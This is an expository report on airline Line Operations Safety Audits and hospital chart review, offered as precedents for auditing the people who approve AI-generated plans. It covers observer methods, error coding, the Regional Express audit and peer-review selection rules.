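# Line Operations Safety Audits and clinical chart review as precedents for auditing people who approve AI-generated plans

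## Two systems that check professional judgment on a fraction of cases

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit in the cockpit on a sample of ordinary airline flights. They record the threats the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it handles both. They do not identify the pilots, and the airline does not discipline anyone over what the observers see. Chart review is the nearest medical counterpart. Clinicians read a patient's record after the event and judge the care that colleagues gave. Hospitals and the bodies that license doctors both use it. Both methods check skilled judgment on a small share of cases, and their long histories bear on the newer job of approving an AI system's plan before it goes ahead.

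### Why only a fraction

Examining skilled work properly takes a long time. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), an account by the method's original developers, reports that an observer may well spend three to four hours writing up a single flight. A clinician who reviews a chart has to reconstruct what a colleague knew and when, often from hurried notes. No airline or hospital could examine all of its staff's work this way.

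Accidents are too rare for an airline to rely on waiting for one and studying it. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for every 759,646 flights, and eight were fatal. An airline with 1,000 flights a day and an average record would have an accident about once every two years. At the 2021–2025 rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, it would have a fatal one about once every fifteen years.

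Numbers this small also fluctuate from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but IATA's measure of fatality risk nearly tripled. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for more than 77% of deaths on board in 2025. A safety manager would learn almost nothing from these figures about how well her own crews cross-check an altitude or brief an approach.

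In hospitals, by contrast, deaths and complications are fairly common. But some patients die despite good care and others recover despite poor care, so a bad result is weak evidence of a bad decision.

### How LOSA began and how far it has spread

In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course in crew resource management (CRM), which trains pilots to communicate, divide the work and monitor one another. Its managers wanted to know whether pilots used any of this training on the line, meaning on ordinary scheduled flights. Their evidence came from simulator sessions and line checks, which are formal pass-or-fail tests of a pilot's performance on a normal flight. Many managers thought these sources exposed gaps in proficiency well but revealed little about how crews actually worked together, so Delta went to a human factors research group at the University of Texas at Austin.

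The researchers worried most that pilots would act differently to impress the observer. A letter to the pilots stressed that the observations were not check rides and that all the data would go straight to the university. Within three months, a team of airline and university observers had collected over 450 observations. TWA, US Airways and American Airlines ran similar audits over the next two years.

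Those early audits rated teamwork. The version now in use dates from 1996, when the Texas group and Continental Airlines ran the first audit built on threat and error management (TEM). Threats arise outside the crew, errors are made by the crew, and the crew can manage or mismanage either. The premise of TEM is that both occur every day, so how the crew handles them matters more than whether they occur. Continental repeated the audit in 2000 and reported large improvements, which did much to make the method popular.

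The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, endorsed LOSA in 1999 and published a manual, *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, in 2002. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an advisory circular, *Line Operations Safety Audits*, in 2006. The circular left the programme voluntary. An airline needs no FAA approval to run a LOSA and has no duty to share the results. A short FAA history differs slightly from other accounts of the early years. It begins with the FAA's own research funding in 1991 and dates the Continental work to 1997.

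By 2003 the developers had counted fifteen airlines and more than 2,200 observed flights. In 2014 the Flight Safety Foundation gave an award to James Klinect, founder of The LOSA Collaborative, a company that runs the audits, and put the company's total at 67 airlines in 25 countries. The company now claims more than 80 passenger and cargo airlines and over 30,000 observations. This is its own count, from an undated page, and the client list in its *Benchmark with the LOSA Archive* includes airlines that no longer exist, so the total is better evidence of how many airlines have ever tried a LOSA than of how many run one in 2026.

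Uptake has also been uneven. In an FAA tally of 94 US airlines, probably from about 2011, 21 used LOSA, 33 monitored flight data and 62 ran a voluntary reporting scheme. Some airlines have since gone further than the original design. The FAA circular recommends a LOSA every three years, but American Airlines has run one continuously since 2017 and extended the method to its dispatchers in 2021.

Even if all the observations in the company's archive had been made in 2025, they would cover fewer than one in a thousand of that year's airline flights.

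### From Codman's cards to record review

Chart review is older than the Line Operations Safety Audit, and its history is more contentious. Ernest Amory Codman joined the surgical staff of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 1895, and from about 1910 he promoted what he called the End Result Idea. Hospital staff would follow every patient long enough to find out whether the treatment had worked, and would learn from the failures, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Ernest A. Codman, MD, FACS, 1869-1940*. A 2015 profile in the magazine Proto reports that the attending physician would fill in a five-by-eight-inch card for each surgical patient, with the diagnosis and how the operation went.

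Codman then asked the hospital to make him surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results over ten years had been better than those of other surgeons. *The End Results of Health Care*, an essay on his career, treats the request as a deliberate provocation to protest promotion by seniority. The following year he chaired a medical society meeting on hospital efficiency and unveiled a cartoon that showed the residents of Boston's wealthy Back Bay as an ostrich with its head in the sand. *Ernest Amory Codman, M.D., and End Results of Medical Care* (Neuhauser, 1990) recounts that his colleagues scorned the effort and that the end-result system did not survive.

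A more routine reform did survive, and it was more useful. Codman helped to create the American College of Surgeons and in 1912 became the first chair of its committee on hospital standardization, according to the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*. The college's first standards required hospitals to write and file a record for every case and to hold regular staff meetings to review cases. The reviews depended on the records, since reviewers can judge only what someone wrote down. The first survey, of almost 700 hospitals, found that about 12% met the standards. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Century Old QI Lessons*, the results were burned in the basement of a New York hotel. By 1931 half of hospitals complied. In 1951 a joint accreditation body, now called the Joint Commission, took over the college's programme.

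Surgical departments review deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality conferences, which have served for nearly 90 years as teaching, peer review and quality assurance, according to the surgeon Russell (2025). This is called triggered review, because a case is selected when something, such as a death, flags it. In a random sample, an uneventful case is as likely to be selected as a disaster. Hospitals and licensing bodies now use both methods. Triggered review finds more problems per chart, but unlike a random sample, it cannot show how good care usually is.

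### Systems or individuals, processes or outcomes

Codman compared surgeons by how their patients fared, whereas a LOSA assesses an airline by having observers watch how crews conduct flights, regardless of the outcome.

The FAA circular uses callouts, phrases that one pilot must speak aloud at set points, to illustrate the difference between assessing a system and assessing an individual. If observers find that 5% of crews get a particular callout wrong during descent and landing, there may be a problem with those crews. If 50% get it wrong, the problem is probably the procedure, which might require the callout at a bad moment or when the pilots have something more important to do.

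The example also shows that an airline cannot use LOSA to find out whether a particular captain is safe. The circular advises at least 50 observations per fleet, and 5% of 50 flights is two or three crews. The airline could not identify those crews because LOSA observers do not write down names, flight numbers or dates. The designers accepted this limit so that observers would see normal behaviour.

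Chart review can serve either purpose. A hospital might read fifty records and discover that its discharge form leads everyone to omit the same thing. A licensing body might read as many to decide whether one doctor should keep practising. Reviewers read the records in much the same way in both cases, but the doctor has far more to fear from the licensing body's review.

The other distinction is between examining a process and examining an outcome. Accident investigators already know that the flight ended badly, and ICAO argues that this knowledge makes the crew's decisions look wrong, although the crew did not know the outcome when they made them. A method that starts from bad outcomes also misses most of what there is to learn, because it never records the errors that were caught or the good habits that contained them. On routine flights, pilots select wrong frequencies and dial wrong altitudes,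 and somebody notices or some other defence catches the error nearly every time.

Process review has its own weakness because it needs an outside standard for what counts as unsafe. ICAO concedes that an industry that monitored only normal flights would have no frame of reference for calling a behaviour dangerous, and that accident investigation supplies one. Similarly, a medical reviewer who faults a treatment relies on what happened to earlier patients.

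### How LOSA differs from an airline's other checks

Airlines monitored their pilots in several ways before LOSA, and they still use those methods. The table lists the main ones as ICAO and the FAA describe them.

| Method | What it assesses | How a flight comes under review | Whose view it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSA | The airline's operation | Observers sample scheduled flights, eventful or not | A neutral third party in the cockpit |
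| Line check | The individual pilot | The pilot is due for a test | An examiner |
| Flight-data monitoring | The operation, through the aircraft's recorded data | Software flags a value outside set limits | The aircraft's instruments |
| Voluntary reports | Events that crews noticed | A crew member chooses to report | The pilot involved |

A line check and a LOSA look almost identical from the jump seat, the spare seat where an observer rides, but they differ in what the pilot stands to lose. A pilot under test follows the rules and avoids the shortcuts that make up much of ordinary flying, which airlines call angel performance. ICAO adds that everyday decisions are a compromise between safety and production. Production pressure is absent in training, so good behaviour there proves little about how a crew will act when it is running late. Klinect and his co-authors warn that a LOSA becomes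 "nothing more than an elaborate line check" if an airline fails to earn its pilots' trust.

Flight-data monitoring, which US airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), covers many more flights than LOSA. American Airlines routinely monitors about 90% of its flights this way, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026) reports 57 existing programmes among US carriers. The recordings show that an aircraft came in too fast, but not that the first officer had noticed and kept quiet.

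Voluntary reports can supply that kind of explanation, and there are many of them. American Airlines logged 10,847 in 2021 under its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A separate national scheme receives 100,000 a year, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA runs it because the FAA recognised that people would hesitate to confess to the agency that enforces the rules.

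People file reports only about things that strike them as odd. ICAO borrows the term "normalization of deviance" for cases where a group works around a clumsy procedure for so long that the workaround becomes the normal way of doing the job. The group doesn't report the workaround because it no longer seems odd to them, but an outside observer might notice it.

None of these methods replaces the others, and the FAA circular describes how findings from one can guide the use of another. If voluntary reports suggest a problem with departures from one airport, the LOSA team can schedule extra observations there. If LOSA observers record many unstable approaches, the airline can set new limits and, until the next audit, use flight data to track whether crews keep to them.

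### The approver of an AI-generated plan

An approver is someone who must consent before a person or machine carries out a plan written by an AI system. The plan might be a sequence of changes to a company's software, a course of treatment or a schedule of purchases. The approver reads the plan, decides whether it is sound, and then lets it proceed, sends it back or stops it.

*Auditing of AI (2024)* already lists LOSA among the safety audits that auditors of AI can learn from, and one lesson it draws is that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it. The paper deals with audits of AI systems and the organisations around them, but an approver's judgment is much closer to what a cockpit observer or chart reviewer examines.

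The first resemblance is the workload. AI systems write plans quickly, so approvals pile up, and checking each one properly takes a second expert's time. Once a plan has run without visible trouble, nothing in ordinary work prompts anyone to find out whether the approver really read it.

Outcomes are a poor guide here too. A careless approver may pass many plans that happen to be harmless, and her record will look the same as that of a colleague who studied every line. Refusals are even harder to judge, because a refused plan never runs and nobody finds out whether it would have done damage.

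## How an airline audit observes a flight

The FAA estimates that a LOSA takes six to twelve months from first planning to final report. Observers fly for one to three of those months. The airline spends the rest winning its pilots' agreement, training the observers and checking what they wrote.

### The ten operating characteristics

LOSA's developers (Klinect and colleagues), ICAO and the FAA all define it by the same ten characteristics. The developers and ICAO count an audit as a LOSA only if it has all ten, while the FAA recommends them.

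1. Observers ride in the jump seat on regularly scheduled flights, never on line checks or training flights.
2. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together.
3. Crews take part voluntarily and may turn an observer away.
4. Observers record nothing that could identify a crew, and the airline does not use the data for discipline.
5. Observers work from a form built on a framework such as threat and error management.
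6. The airline picks observers whom its pilots trust, then trains and calibrates them.
7. A trusted site, inside or outside the airline, holds the data.
8. A group of the airline's own experts verifies the data before anyone analyses them.
9. The analysis ends in targets for improvement.
10. The airline reports the results, and what it plans to do about them, to its pilots.

Klinect and colleagues assign five of these (joint sponsorship, voluntary participation, anonymity, trusted observers and feedback) to building the pilots' trust in the process.

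### Preparing the audit

A steering committee plans the audit, with members from flight operations, training, the safety department and the pilots' association. To show why the membership should be broad, ICAO's manual gives the example of a large airline whose safety department put observers in cockpits on its own initiative. The data were valid, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened by another department telling them what was wrong and were not very receptive to the findings. A few years later the airline ran a successful LOSA with those departments and the union as joint owners.

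Management and the union then sign an agreement that guarantees these protections. The LOSA Collaborative refuses to work for an airline that has not signed one. Every pilot receives a letter from both sides at least a month before the first observation and a reminder a week before. US Airways sent such a letter in October 2000, announcing about five weeks of observations by the airline's own pilots and three observers from the University of Texas.

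The committee also decides when to observe flights and what to focus on. A first LOSA usually samples the whole operation, while a later one may concentrate on a new aircraft type or on airports with worrying reports. The FAA advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident or incident, because pilots will be unusually sensitive to observation and the observers would not see normal flying. The committee divides the observations among the fleets roughly in proportion to their departures, but gives each fleet at least 50.

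Management and the union each list the people they would accept as observers, and the airline invites those on both lists. Most are active line pilots. Each observes 10 to 15 flights, with no more than two in a day, so an audit of 150 domestic flights needs at least ten observers. An audit of 300 flights that includes international routes needs 20 to 25. The limit exists mainly because of the time observers spend writing. Each flight takes three to four hours to write up, so an observer with 15 flights may spend 45 to 60 hours on write-ups.

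When possible, observers ride with fleets other than their own, which keeps their attention on the overall operation. The FAA suggests drawing 10 to 20 percent of the team from outside the airline. Pilots who have observed at other airlines give the airline a point of comparison for its own observers, and they notice problems its staff have grown used to. The LOSA Collaborative typically sends two or three retired pilots.

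In the developers' version, training usually lasts five days, with two in the classroom, two on trial flights and one to compare notes and recalibrate. Trainees practise on short written scenes. In one from the FAA circular, a captain asks for an extra 5,000 pounds of fuel, the ground crew loads 2,000 pounds too little, and the first officer notices. The correct answer is one threat and no errors, because the ground crew made the mistake, not the flight crew. In another, a first officer runs the descent checklist from memory, against procedure. The captain notices but does nothing about it, and every switch turns out to be set correctly. Trainees should still record an error, one that the captain detected but ignored and that had no consequences.

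After the trial flights, a trainer discusses each observation with the observer who wrote it. If the account lacks detail and the observer can no longer remember what is missing, the trainer discards it and sends the observer on another flight. The coordinator may drop observers who do not meet the standard, so the FAA suggests training more people than the audit needs.

### On the flight deck

The observer introduces herself to the crew, asks permission to ride along and steps away so the two pilots can discuss it. She carries a copy of the signed letter in case they have questions. If they decline, she finds another flight and does not ask why. Klinect and his co-authors report that few crews refuse, and they consider many refusals grounds for suspending the project at once.

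The observer keeps a small notebook in the cockpit and writes only enough to jog her memory, because filling in a form behind the pilots would distract them. She speaks up about a danger only if it is serious and immediate. During the cruise, when the workload is low, she may ask a few set questions, such as how line flying differs from what the crew learned in training. Crews often ask afterwards how they did, and she politely declines to tell them, because even a friendly debriefing would put her in the role of an examiner.

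The observer then writes up each phase of the flight, describing what happened, the circumstances, and how the crew responded. The audit's developers tell novices to write the story of the flight and leave difficult coding to the analysts. Nobody can later recover a detail the observer left out, but an analyst can add a missing code months afterward if the story is complete.

### Coding one flight

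An outside event or someone else's mistake counts as a threat only if it complicates the flight and needs the crew's attention. A crew error is any act or omission that departs from what the crew or the organisation intended. ICAO's 2002 manual sorts errors into five types: intentional noncompliance, procedural, communication, proficiency (a lack of knowledge or flying skill) and operational decision. The FAA circular divides them more simply into handling, procedural and communication errors.

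The observer records who made each error, who detected it, how the crew responded and the outcome. The crew can trap the error, make it worse or fail to respond. The error can be inconsequential, or it can lead to another error or to an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed or configuration that clearly reduces safety margins. The observer also codes the crew's response to any undesired aircraft state.

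In an invented example, the first officer is flying the aircraft. During the climb, the captain dials a wrong radio frequency, and the first officer notices and corrects it. During the descent, air traffic control switches the flight to a different runway at short notice, and the captain starts to reprogram the flight computer. The controller clears the aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet. The first officer sets 3,000 on the autopilot panel, and the captain, still typing, forgets the cross-check that the airline's procedures require. The aircraft descends past 4,000 feet before the captain notices the altitude at 3,700 and speaks up. The first officer climbs back, and they land without further trouble.

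Under ICAO's 2002 code book, an observer could code the flight like this:

| Event | Code | Who detected it | Crew response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain dials wrong frequency | Procedural error 261 | First officer | Trapped | Inconsequential |
| Late runway change | Threat 50 | Not coded for threats | Mismanaged | Linked to the next two errors |
| First officer sets 3,000 feet instead of 4,000 | Procedural error 235 | Nobody | Failed to respond | Additional error |
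| Captain omits the cross-check | Procedural error 234 | Nobody | Failed to respond | Undesired aircraft state |
| Aircraft descends below 4,000 feet | Undesired state 40, vertical deviation | Captain | Mitigated | Recovery |

The runway change counts as mismanaged only because errors followed from it. If the first officer had set the right altitude, the change could have counted as a well-managed threat, even with the captain handling it in the same way. The coding therefore still depends partly on outcomes, although much smaller ones than an accident investigation considers.

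The observer must judge whether the captain forgot the missing cross-check, which would be a procedural error, or chose to skip it, which the code book lists separately under intentional noncompliance. On the sample flight in ICAO's manual, two pilots failed to verify several altitude changes during a climb. The observer coded this as intentional because it happened repeatedly, but another observer might have coded it differently.

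ICAO's rule about other people's mistakes would easily apply to someone who approves AI-generated plans. A flaw in the plan would be a threat, because it arises outside the approver's influence, while approving the plan without noticing the flaw would be the approver's own error.

### Rating the crew's behaviour

The observer also rates how the crew worked, on a scale from 1 to 4. The form in ICAO's manual groups the behaviours under planning, execution, and reviewing or modifying plans, and asks for separate ratings in different phases of the flight. For the descent of the invented flight, the ratings might include these:

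| Rating | Meaning | On the invented flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, poor | The performance had safety implications | Monitoring and cross-checking: neither pilot verified the altitude setting |
| 2, marginal | Barely adequate | Workload management: the captain kept typing while a new clearance came in |
| 3, good | Effective | Briefing: the crew had discussed the original approach fully and without hurry |
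| 4, outstanding | Truly noteworthy | Nothing |

Ratings can vary widely within one flight. On ICAO's sample flight, the captain's briefing omitted that construction had closed the last 2,000 feet of the departure runway. The crew had no plan for a rejected take-off and scored 1 for managing contingencies. A few hours later, the crew's approach briefing scored 4. The observer coded five errors, one of which led to a landing left of the centreline, but still rated the crew's overall effectiveness as 3.

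A count of errors alone would have left out the good approach briefing and the crew's calm response to a late runway change. But the ratings are hard to reconcile with the FAA's instruction that observers record performance without evaluating it, because rating a briefing "marginal" takes much more judgment than noting a thunderstorm.

### Verification, report and repeat

An analyst first compares each narrative with its codes, adds any codes the observer missed and corrects doubtful ones. Then three to five people from the airline's departments and the pilots' association hold a verification meeting, also known as a data-cleaning roundtable. The FAA excludes the observers from this meeting. The group checks the recorded threats and errors against the airline's current manuals. If an observer logged a missed callout on approach as an error but the manual doesn't require that callout, the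 group deletes the entry. ICAO warns that preparing the data typically takes longer than collecting it.

The meeting holds all the observers to one standard. It also makes unwelcome results harder for managers to dismiss, since their own colleagues have approved the data. Its weakness is that errors are judged against the airline's manual. If the manual omits a callout it should require, deleting an observer's entry about that callout could remove the evidence of the gap. ICAO's definition of error partly guards against this, because a decision that needlessly increases risk counts as an error even where no rule forbids it. Regional Express, an Australian airline, also kept its deleted errors in a secondary database for later review. Its safety manager describes this practice in *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit* (Eames-Brown, 2007), a report published by the Australian Transport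 Safety Bureau.

Once the data are clean, the analysts look for patterns. The FAA's rule is that an error made by 5 percent of crews suggests a problem with the crews, while one made by 50 percent suggests a problem with the procedure. The rule doesn't cover an error made by 20 percent, so analysts have to go back to the narratives. They can also compare the results with those of other airlines. Eames-Brown points out that if pilots at several airlines make the same error, the aircraft, the airport or the manual is more likely to be at fault than any individual.

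The final report typically has 60 pages of charts and percentages. The airline also receives a log of every threat and error and the narrative of every flight, all without the observers' names. A reader who finds a high rate of some error can look up the flights where it happened and see what led to it.

ICAO wants the audit report to describe problems and leave the solutions to the departments that know the work. The report yields a short list of targets, such as fewer dispatch errors at the airline's hub or a simpler checklist before departure. The airline then analyses each target, weighs and funds possible changes, makes them and gives them time to settle. Pilots should hear the results and the plans soon after the audit, or they will conclude that nothing came of it.

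The FAA's three-year interval between audits is meant to leave time to review the findings, act on them and monitor the results. In the circular's hypothetical example, an airline finds unstable approaches on 16 percent of flights and sets a target of 8 percent. Three years later the figure has fallen to 12 percent, and the airline keeps the target. A repeat audit can also show whether an improvement was superficial. For example, crews may complete more of the checklists meant to catch errors but catch no more errors than before.

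### Regional Express, 2005

Few airlines publish their audits, so the Regional Express report is unusually useful. After Australia's Ansett group collapsed in 2001, new owners formed Regional Express by merging two of the group's regional subsidiaries, Hazelton and Kendell, and cut the combined workforce from 1,200 to 550. Crews from the two subsidiaries had flown the same aircraft types using significantly different procedures, and they did not fly together until November 2003. Management suspected that some of the old habits had survived in ways that formal checks would not reveal.

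Australia's transport safety bureau paid for the audit with a research grant. LOSA had been too expensive for most regional airlines, and *Threat-and-Error Detectives* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that Regional Express and an unnamed New Zealand operator were the first regional airlines in the world to try it. In February 2005 Regional Express asked for volunteers among its captains and first officers. It excluded the staff who trained and tested pilots, reasoning that LOSA works best without them.

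During April and May 2005, six observers completed 57 flights in and out of 26 airports, fewer than the 60 to 70 the planners had hoped for. Three first officers made 39 of the observations, one captain made 12, and two outsiders from The LOSA Collaborative made only six. The observers flew with many crews more than once, so the 57 flights show the habits of only 30 crews.

All 57 flights met at least one threat, with an average of 4.9 per flight. Of the 281 threats, 59 percent came from the environment and 41 percent from the airline's own operation. Air traffic control and bad weather each affected 54 percent of flights, and problems with ground and ramp work, such as loading and fuelling, affected 46 percent. Nearly half of the environmental threats came during descent, approach and landing, whereas 82 of the 114 airline threats came before take-off. An airline has more control over late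 paperwork and careless loading than over thunderstorms, so Regional Express could use these figures to decide where to start.

The published report describes the categories of error in detail but gives no error rates. The airline received those, along with the crews' ratings, in a confidential version. The public version therefore mostly describes the conditions in which the pilots worked, with little about how well they coped. The comparison with other airlines was also weaker than it would be for a large carrier, because the benchmark was the average of the last ten airlines to complete a LOSA, and every earlier participant had flown jets larger than the Regional Express turboprops.

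Observers had to explain any rating other than "good". When they rated a behaviour in several phases of a flight, a single low or high score determined that behaviour's rating for the whole flight. They also interviewed crews during the cruise, and 23 of the 30 crews were able to answer. Among other things, the observers asked what was likely to cause the airline's next incident or accident.

The memo introducing the audit promised pilots that the outside company would give the airline "statistical information only", but the airline also received a full narrative of every observed flight and the crews' interview answers word for word. Although the records carried no names, there were only 30 crews, so a colleague might recognise a story or a turn of phrase.

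After the audit, Regional Express reviewed its training and checking policies, built databases to compare pilots' results against internal benchmarks, and introduced targeted remedial programmes. Eames-Brown does not link any of these changes to a particular finding. The airline was considering an audit run by its own staff for late 2007 or early 2008.

### Continuous audits

Everything described so far is a snapshot audit, which collects and analyses its data within a fixed period. An airline can also run a continuous LOSA, with observations that go on from year to year and verification meetings at intervals. The company that sells both compares them in The LOSA Collaborative's *What is the difference between a Continuous and Snapshot LOSA?*

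A continuous programme gives the airline a steady supply of data, flexible timing and the option of pausing. But it relies on the same team of observers, who the company warns are susceptible to groupthink. A snapshot uses people who observe only once and see the operation fresh. It ends with a single presentation that jolts the organisation, while findings from a continuous audit usually go to whoever asks for them. In 2006 the FAA similarly advised airlines to finish their observations within three months so that the results would not lose their impact.

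### Maintenance, ramp and air traffic control

Airlines have adapted the method for the mechanics who service aircraft and the ramp crews who load and fuel them. These versions depend less on written narrative. According to *Mining Maintenance Data* (Werfelman, 2013), observers fill in structured checklists and the airline can keep and analyse the data itself. One colleague normally observes a maintenance job, or two if the job is as complex as an engine change. Two or three observe an aircraft's turnaround at the gate.

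The "A" in these versions stands for "assessment" rather than "audit", to distance them from the audits that workers already knew. The FAA acknowledges that people may change their behaviour when a programme starts, but it expects them to gradually return to their normal habits when the observers are peers. Workers can refuse to be observed, although each company defines what voluntary participation means.

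Marie Langer and Graham Braithwaite of Cranfield University tested a maintenance version of the audit at a British facility. Werfelman reports that they found errors in 86 percent of observations, mostly departures from procedure and mostly without consequences. In 34 percent of observations, errors led to an undesired state. Examples included parts of an aircraft that nobody had checked for damage, and workers who certified a job before completing every checklist item. The second example is close to the approver's situation, because in both cases a signature is supposed to mean that someone has checked the work.

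Extra inspections can add little, as a 2003 incident that the researchers cite shows. A large access door came off a Boeing 777 after take-off from Gatwick. Investigators thought maintenance workers had probably fastened only one of its 13 catches. Nine people had since carried out 11 walk-round inspections, and none of them had noticed.

The Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS) is a similar method for air traffic control. *Normal operations safety survey*, a dissertation on the method, credits its development to ICAO working with air traffic control providers, controllers' representatives, regulators and academics. Trained air traffic staff watch over a controller's shoulder and record threats, errors and undesired states, much as a LOSA observer does. Controllers authorise what other people will do next, so their work is closer than a pilot's to approving plans.

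NOSS is well past the trial stage. Flight Safety Australia reports a total of about 4,500 observations in countries including Canada, Ireland, South Korea and the United States, while ICAO slides give more than 6,000. Airservices Australia, the national air traffic provider, has run five rounds since 2012, first with controllers who handle aircraft en route and later also with those in airport towers.

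## How clinical chart review selects and judges records

A clinician who reviews a chart usually knows how the patient fared, unlike a cockpit observer, who does not know how the flight will end. In most hospital reviews, the committee also knows whose work it is judging, and that person can lose the right to practise at that hospital.

### One record's path through a hospital

American hospitals write their own peer-review procedures, so the details vary. The case below is invented, but its steps are typical.

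On a Saturday evening, a 68-year-old man comes to the emergency department with stomach pain and vomiting. The physician examines him, orders blood tests, diagnoses gastroenteritis and sends him home. Two days later he returns with a ruptured appendix, and surgeons operate that night.

The hospital's software flags the record because the man went home from the emergency department and needed admission within 72 hours. A nurse in the quality department then checks that the flag is correct, since hospital codes are sometimes wrong, and that the second visit was related to the first. She would have closed the case if he had come back with a broken wrist. Because the visits are related, she writes a short summary and sends it to the peer-review committee.

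The committee's chair needs a reviewer who knows emergency medicine and has no stake in the result. This excludes the treating physician, ideally her business partners and rivals, and anyone else who cared for the man. The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits US hospitals, requires a hospital's leaders to define conflicts of interest in writing. A department of six physicians may have nobody who qualifies, in which case the chart has to go to an outside reviewer.

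The reviewer reads the notes from both visits and fills in a scoring form. *Use an effective rating system for case peer review*, a guide from the Credentialing Resource Center, recommends separate scores for the outcome, the care and the documentation, so that a reviewer does not confuse untidy notes with bad medicine. It also recommends a middle score such as "care controversial". A reviewer who can choose only between "appropriate" and "inappropriate" will pick "appropriate" even when she partly disagrees with the care. Here she records a major adverse outcome and controversial care, and gives "judgment" as the reason. She also notes that the chart mentions only one examination of the abdomen.

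Before settling the score, the committee asks the treating physician for her account. She replies that she examined the man again but forgot to record it, that the CT scanner had a three-hour queue, and that he wanted to go home. Nobody can confirm the second examination. The committee keeps the score at "controversial", sends her a letter about documentation and asks the radiology department about the queue.

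An observer watching the work, as in a cockpit audit, would have seen the queue and any second examination, but the committee learned of them only because it asked.

The consequences of a poor score are often mild. At a Californian surgery centre described by Becker's ASC Review, the review committee mostly uses deficient charts to teach physicians to keep better ones. But the score stays in the physician's file, and several poor scores could lead to a closer review. The hospital might then move to restrict or end the physician's privileges, which are its permission to do particular kinds of work there. If it does, the Joint Commission requires a fair hearing before a committee that includes impartial peers, and a way to appeal.

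### Four ways to select records

The man's record came up for review because of a trigger. Hospitals and regulators also use three other methods.

| Method | Why a record comes up | What reviewers can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Chance | How common a problem is among all patients | Most of the charts are uneventful |
| Triggers | An event such as a death, a complaint or a quick return | Where harm is likely to have occurred | Bad decisions that did no visible damage stay hidden |
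| Fixed quota | A rule sets a number or share of charts | Whether anything is plainly wrong in each clinician's or department's work | The number alone does not settle which charts to read |
| Focused review | A clinician is new, or someone has questioned her work | Whether this person can do this job | The results do not apply to anyone else |

The selection methods overlap, since a quota of charts can be filled at random, from flagged cases or with whichever charts are easiest to reach. The Californian centre picks one of its 17 physicians each month to review 30 charts, none of them the reviewer's own. The checklist covers the accuracy and completeness of the notes, so a surgeon who keeps good notes but has poor judgment could pass every review.

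Triggers save reviewers a lot of reading. Weingart and colleagues compared Medicare patients whose records showed a complication with matched patients whose records did not. According to AHRQ PSNet (2007), a US government patient-safety site, physicians found possible quality problems at much higher rates in the flagged group.

Even so, most flagged charts show no missed diagnosis. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians reviewed 288 flagged records from nine hospitals in one health system. In 191 of them, the patient had gone home from the emergency department and needed admission within 72 hours, like the man with the appendix. The physicians judged that colleagues had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 21 of these cases. In the other 97, the patient had gone to an ordinary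 ward and needed intensive care within 24 hours, and the physicians judged that colleagues had missed a chance in 18. A typical chart took five minutes to review, so finding each missed diagnosis would take about 45 minutes of a physician's time in the first group and 27 minutes in the second.

Neither trigger would flag a patient who recovered despite the wrong diagnosis, or one whose second visit was to a hospital outside the system.

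### What the Joint Commission requires

Ongoing professional practice evaluation is one of two ways the Joint Commission expects hospitals to evaluate their clinicians, and it covers everyone with privileges. Each department chooses what data to collect, and the medical staff as a whole approves the choice. The hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke a clinician's privileges, which last at most three years.

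Focused professional practice evaluation is a closer look at one clinician for a limited period. The Joint Commission's guidance page for hospitals, *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, requires it for every new privilege, with no exemption for experience or reputation. A surgeon with thirty years' experience goes through it when she joins a new hospital, and again if she later asks to perform a new procedure. Hospitals can also use it when someone questions an established clinician's competence. They must define in advance what triggers the evaluation, which can be a single incident or a trend.

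These requirements do not specify a number or percentage of charts to review. The guidance lists periodic chart review as one possible source of information, along with complaints, infection rates and the opinions of colleagues. In principle, a hospital could comply while reading very few charts.

The current version took effect in January 2026 as part of a large simplification. *Joint Commission Update 2026*, a presentation by one of the organisation's officials (Vargas, 2026), shows the number of hospital requirements falling from 1,551 to 774. The rules on evaluating clinicians remain under new numbers, MS.18.02.01 for focused evaluation and MS.18.02.03 for ongoing evaluation. In *Accreditation 360* (2025), a webinar on the changes, the Joint Commission assured hospitals that the expectations for medical staff had not changed.

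Many hospitals had trouble meeting those expectations. Five of the ten medical-staff requirements that inspectors cited most often in 2025 concerned ongoing or focused evaluation. Vargas reports that some hospitals had collected the same data for every specialty, such as length of stay and how promptly doctors completed their records. These are poor measures of an anaesthetist's or a radiologist's skill. Other hospitals relied on a department chief's opinion. Some had policies that required them to evaluate clinicians twice a year but did so only every two years, when privileges came up for renewal.

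An organisation that audits people who approve AI-generated plans could easily make the first of these mistakes. Its logs would already contain the number of approvals and the time each took, but neither would measure whether the approver had understood the plan.

### State quotas for nurse practitioners' charts

Some US states set numbers for chart review. In many states, nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe, must work under an agreement with a physician that often includes chart review.

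The Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure requires the physician to review a random sample of the nurse practitioner's charts every month, covering 10 percent of the patients she saw or 20 charts, whichever is less. If she saw 400 patients, the physician reads 20 charts, or 5 percent. Patients the two have already discussed that month count towards the total. The physician keeps a log of the reviews, and the board can inspect the programme.

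Under the rule, either the physician or software may choose the sample, and the charts should represent the variety of patients. A physician who picks charts by hand does not produce a random sample, even when trying to be fair, and may avoid long, complicated charts without noticing.

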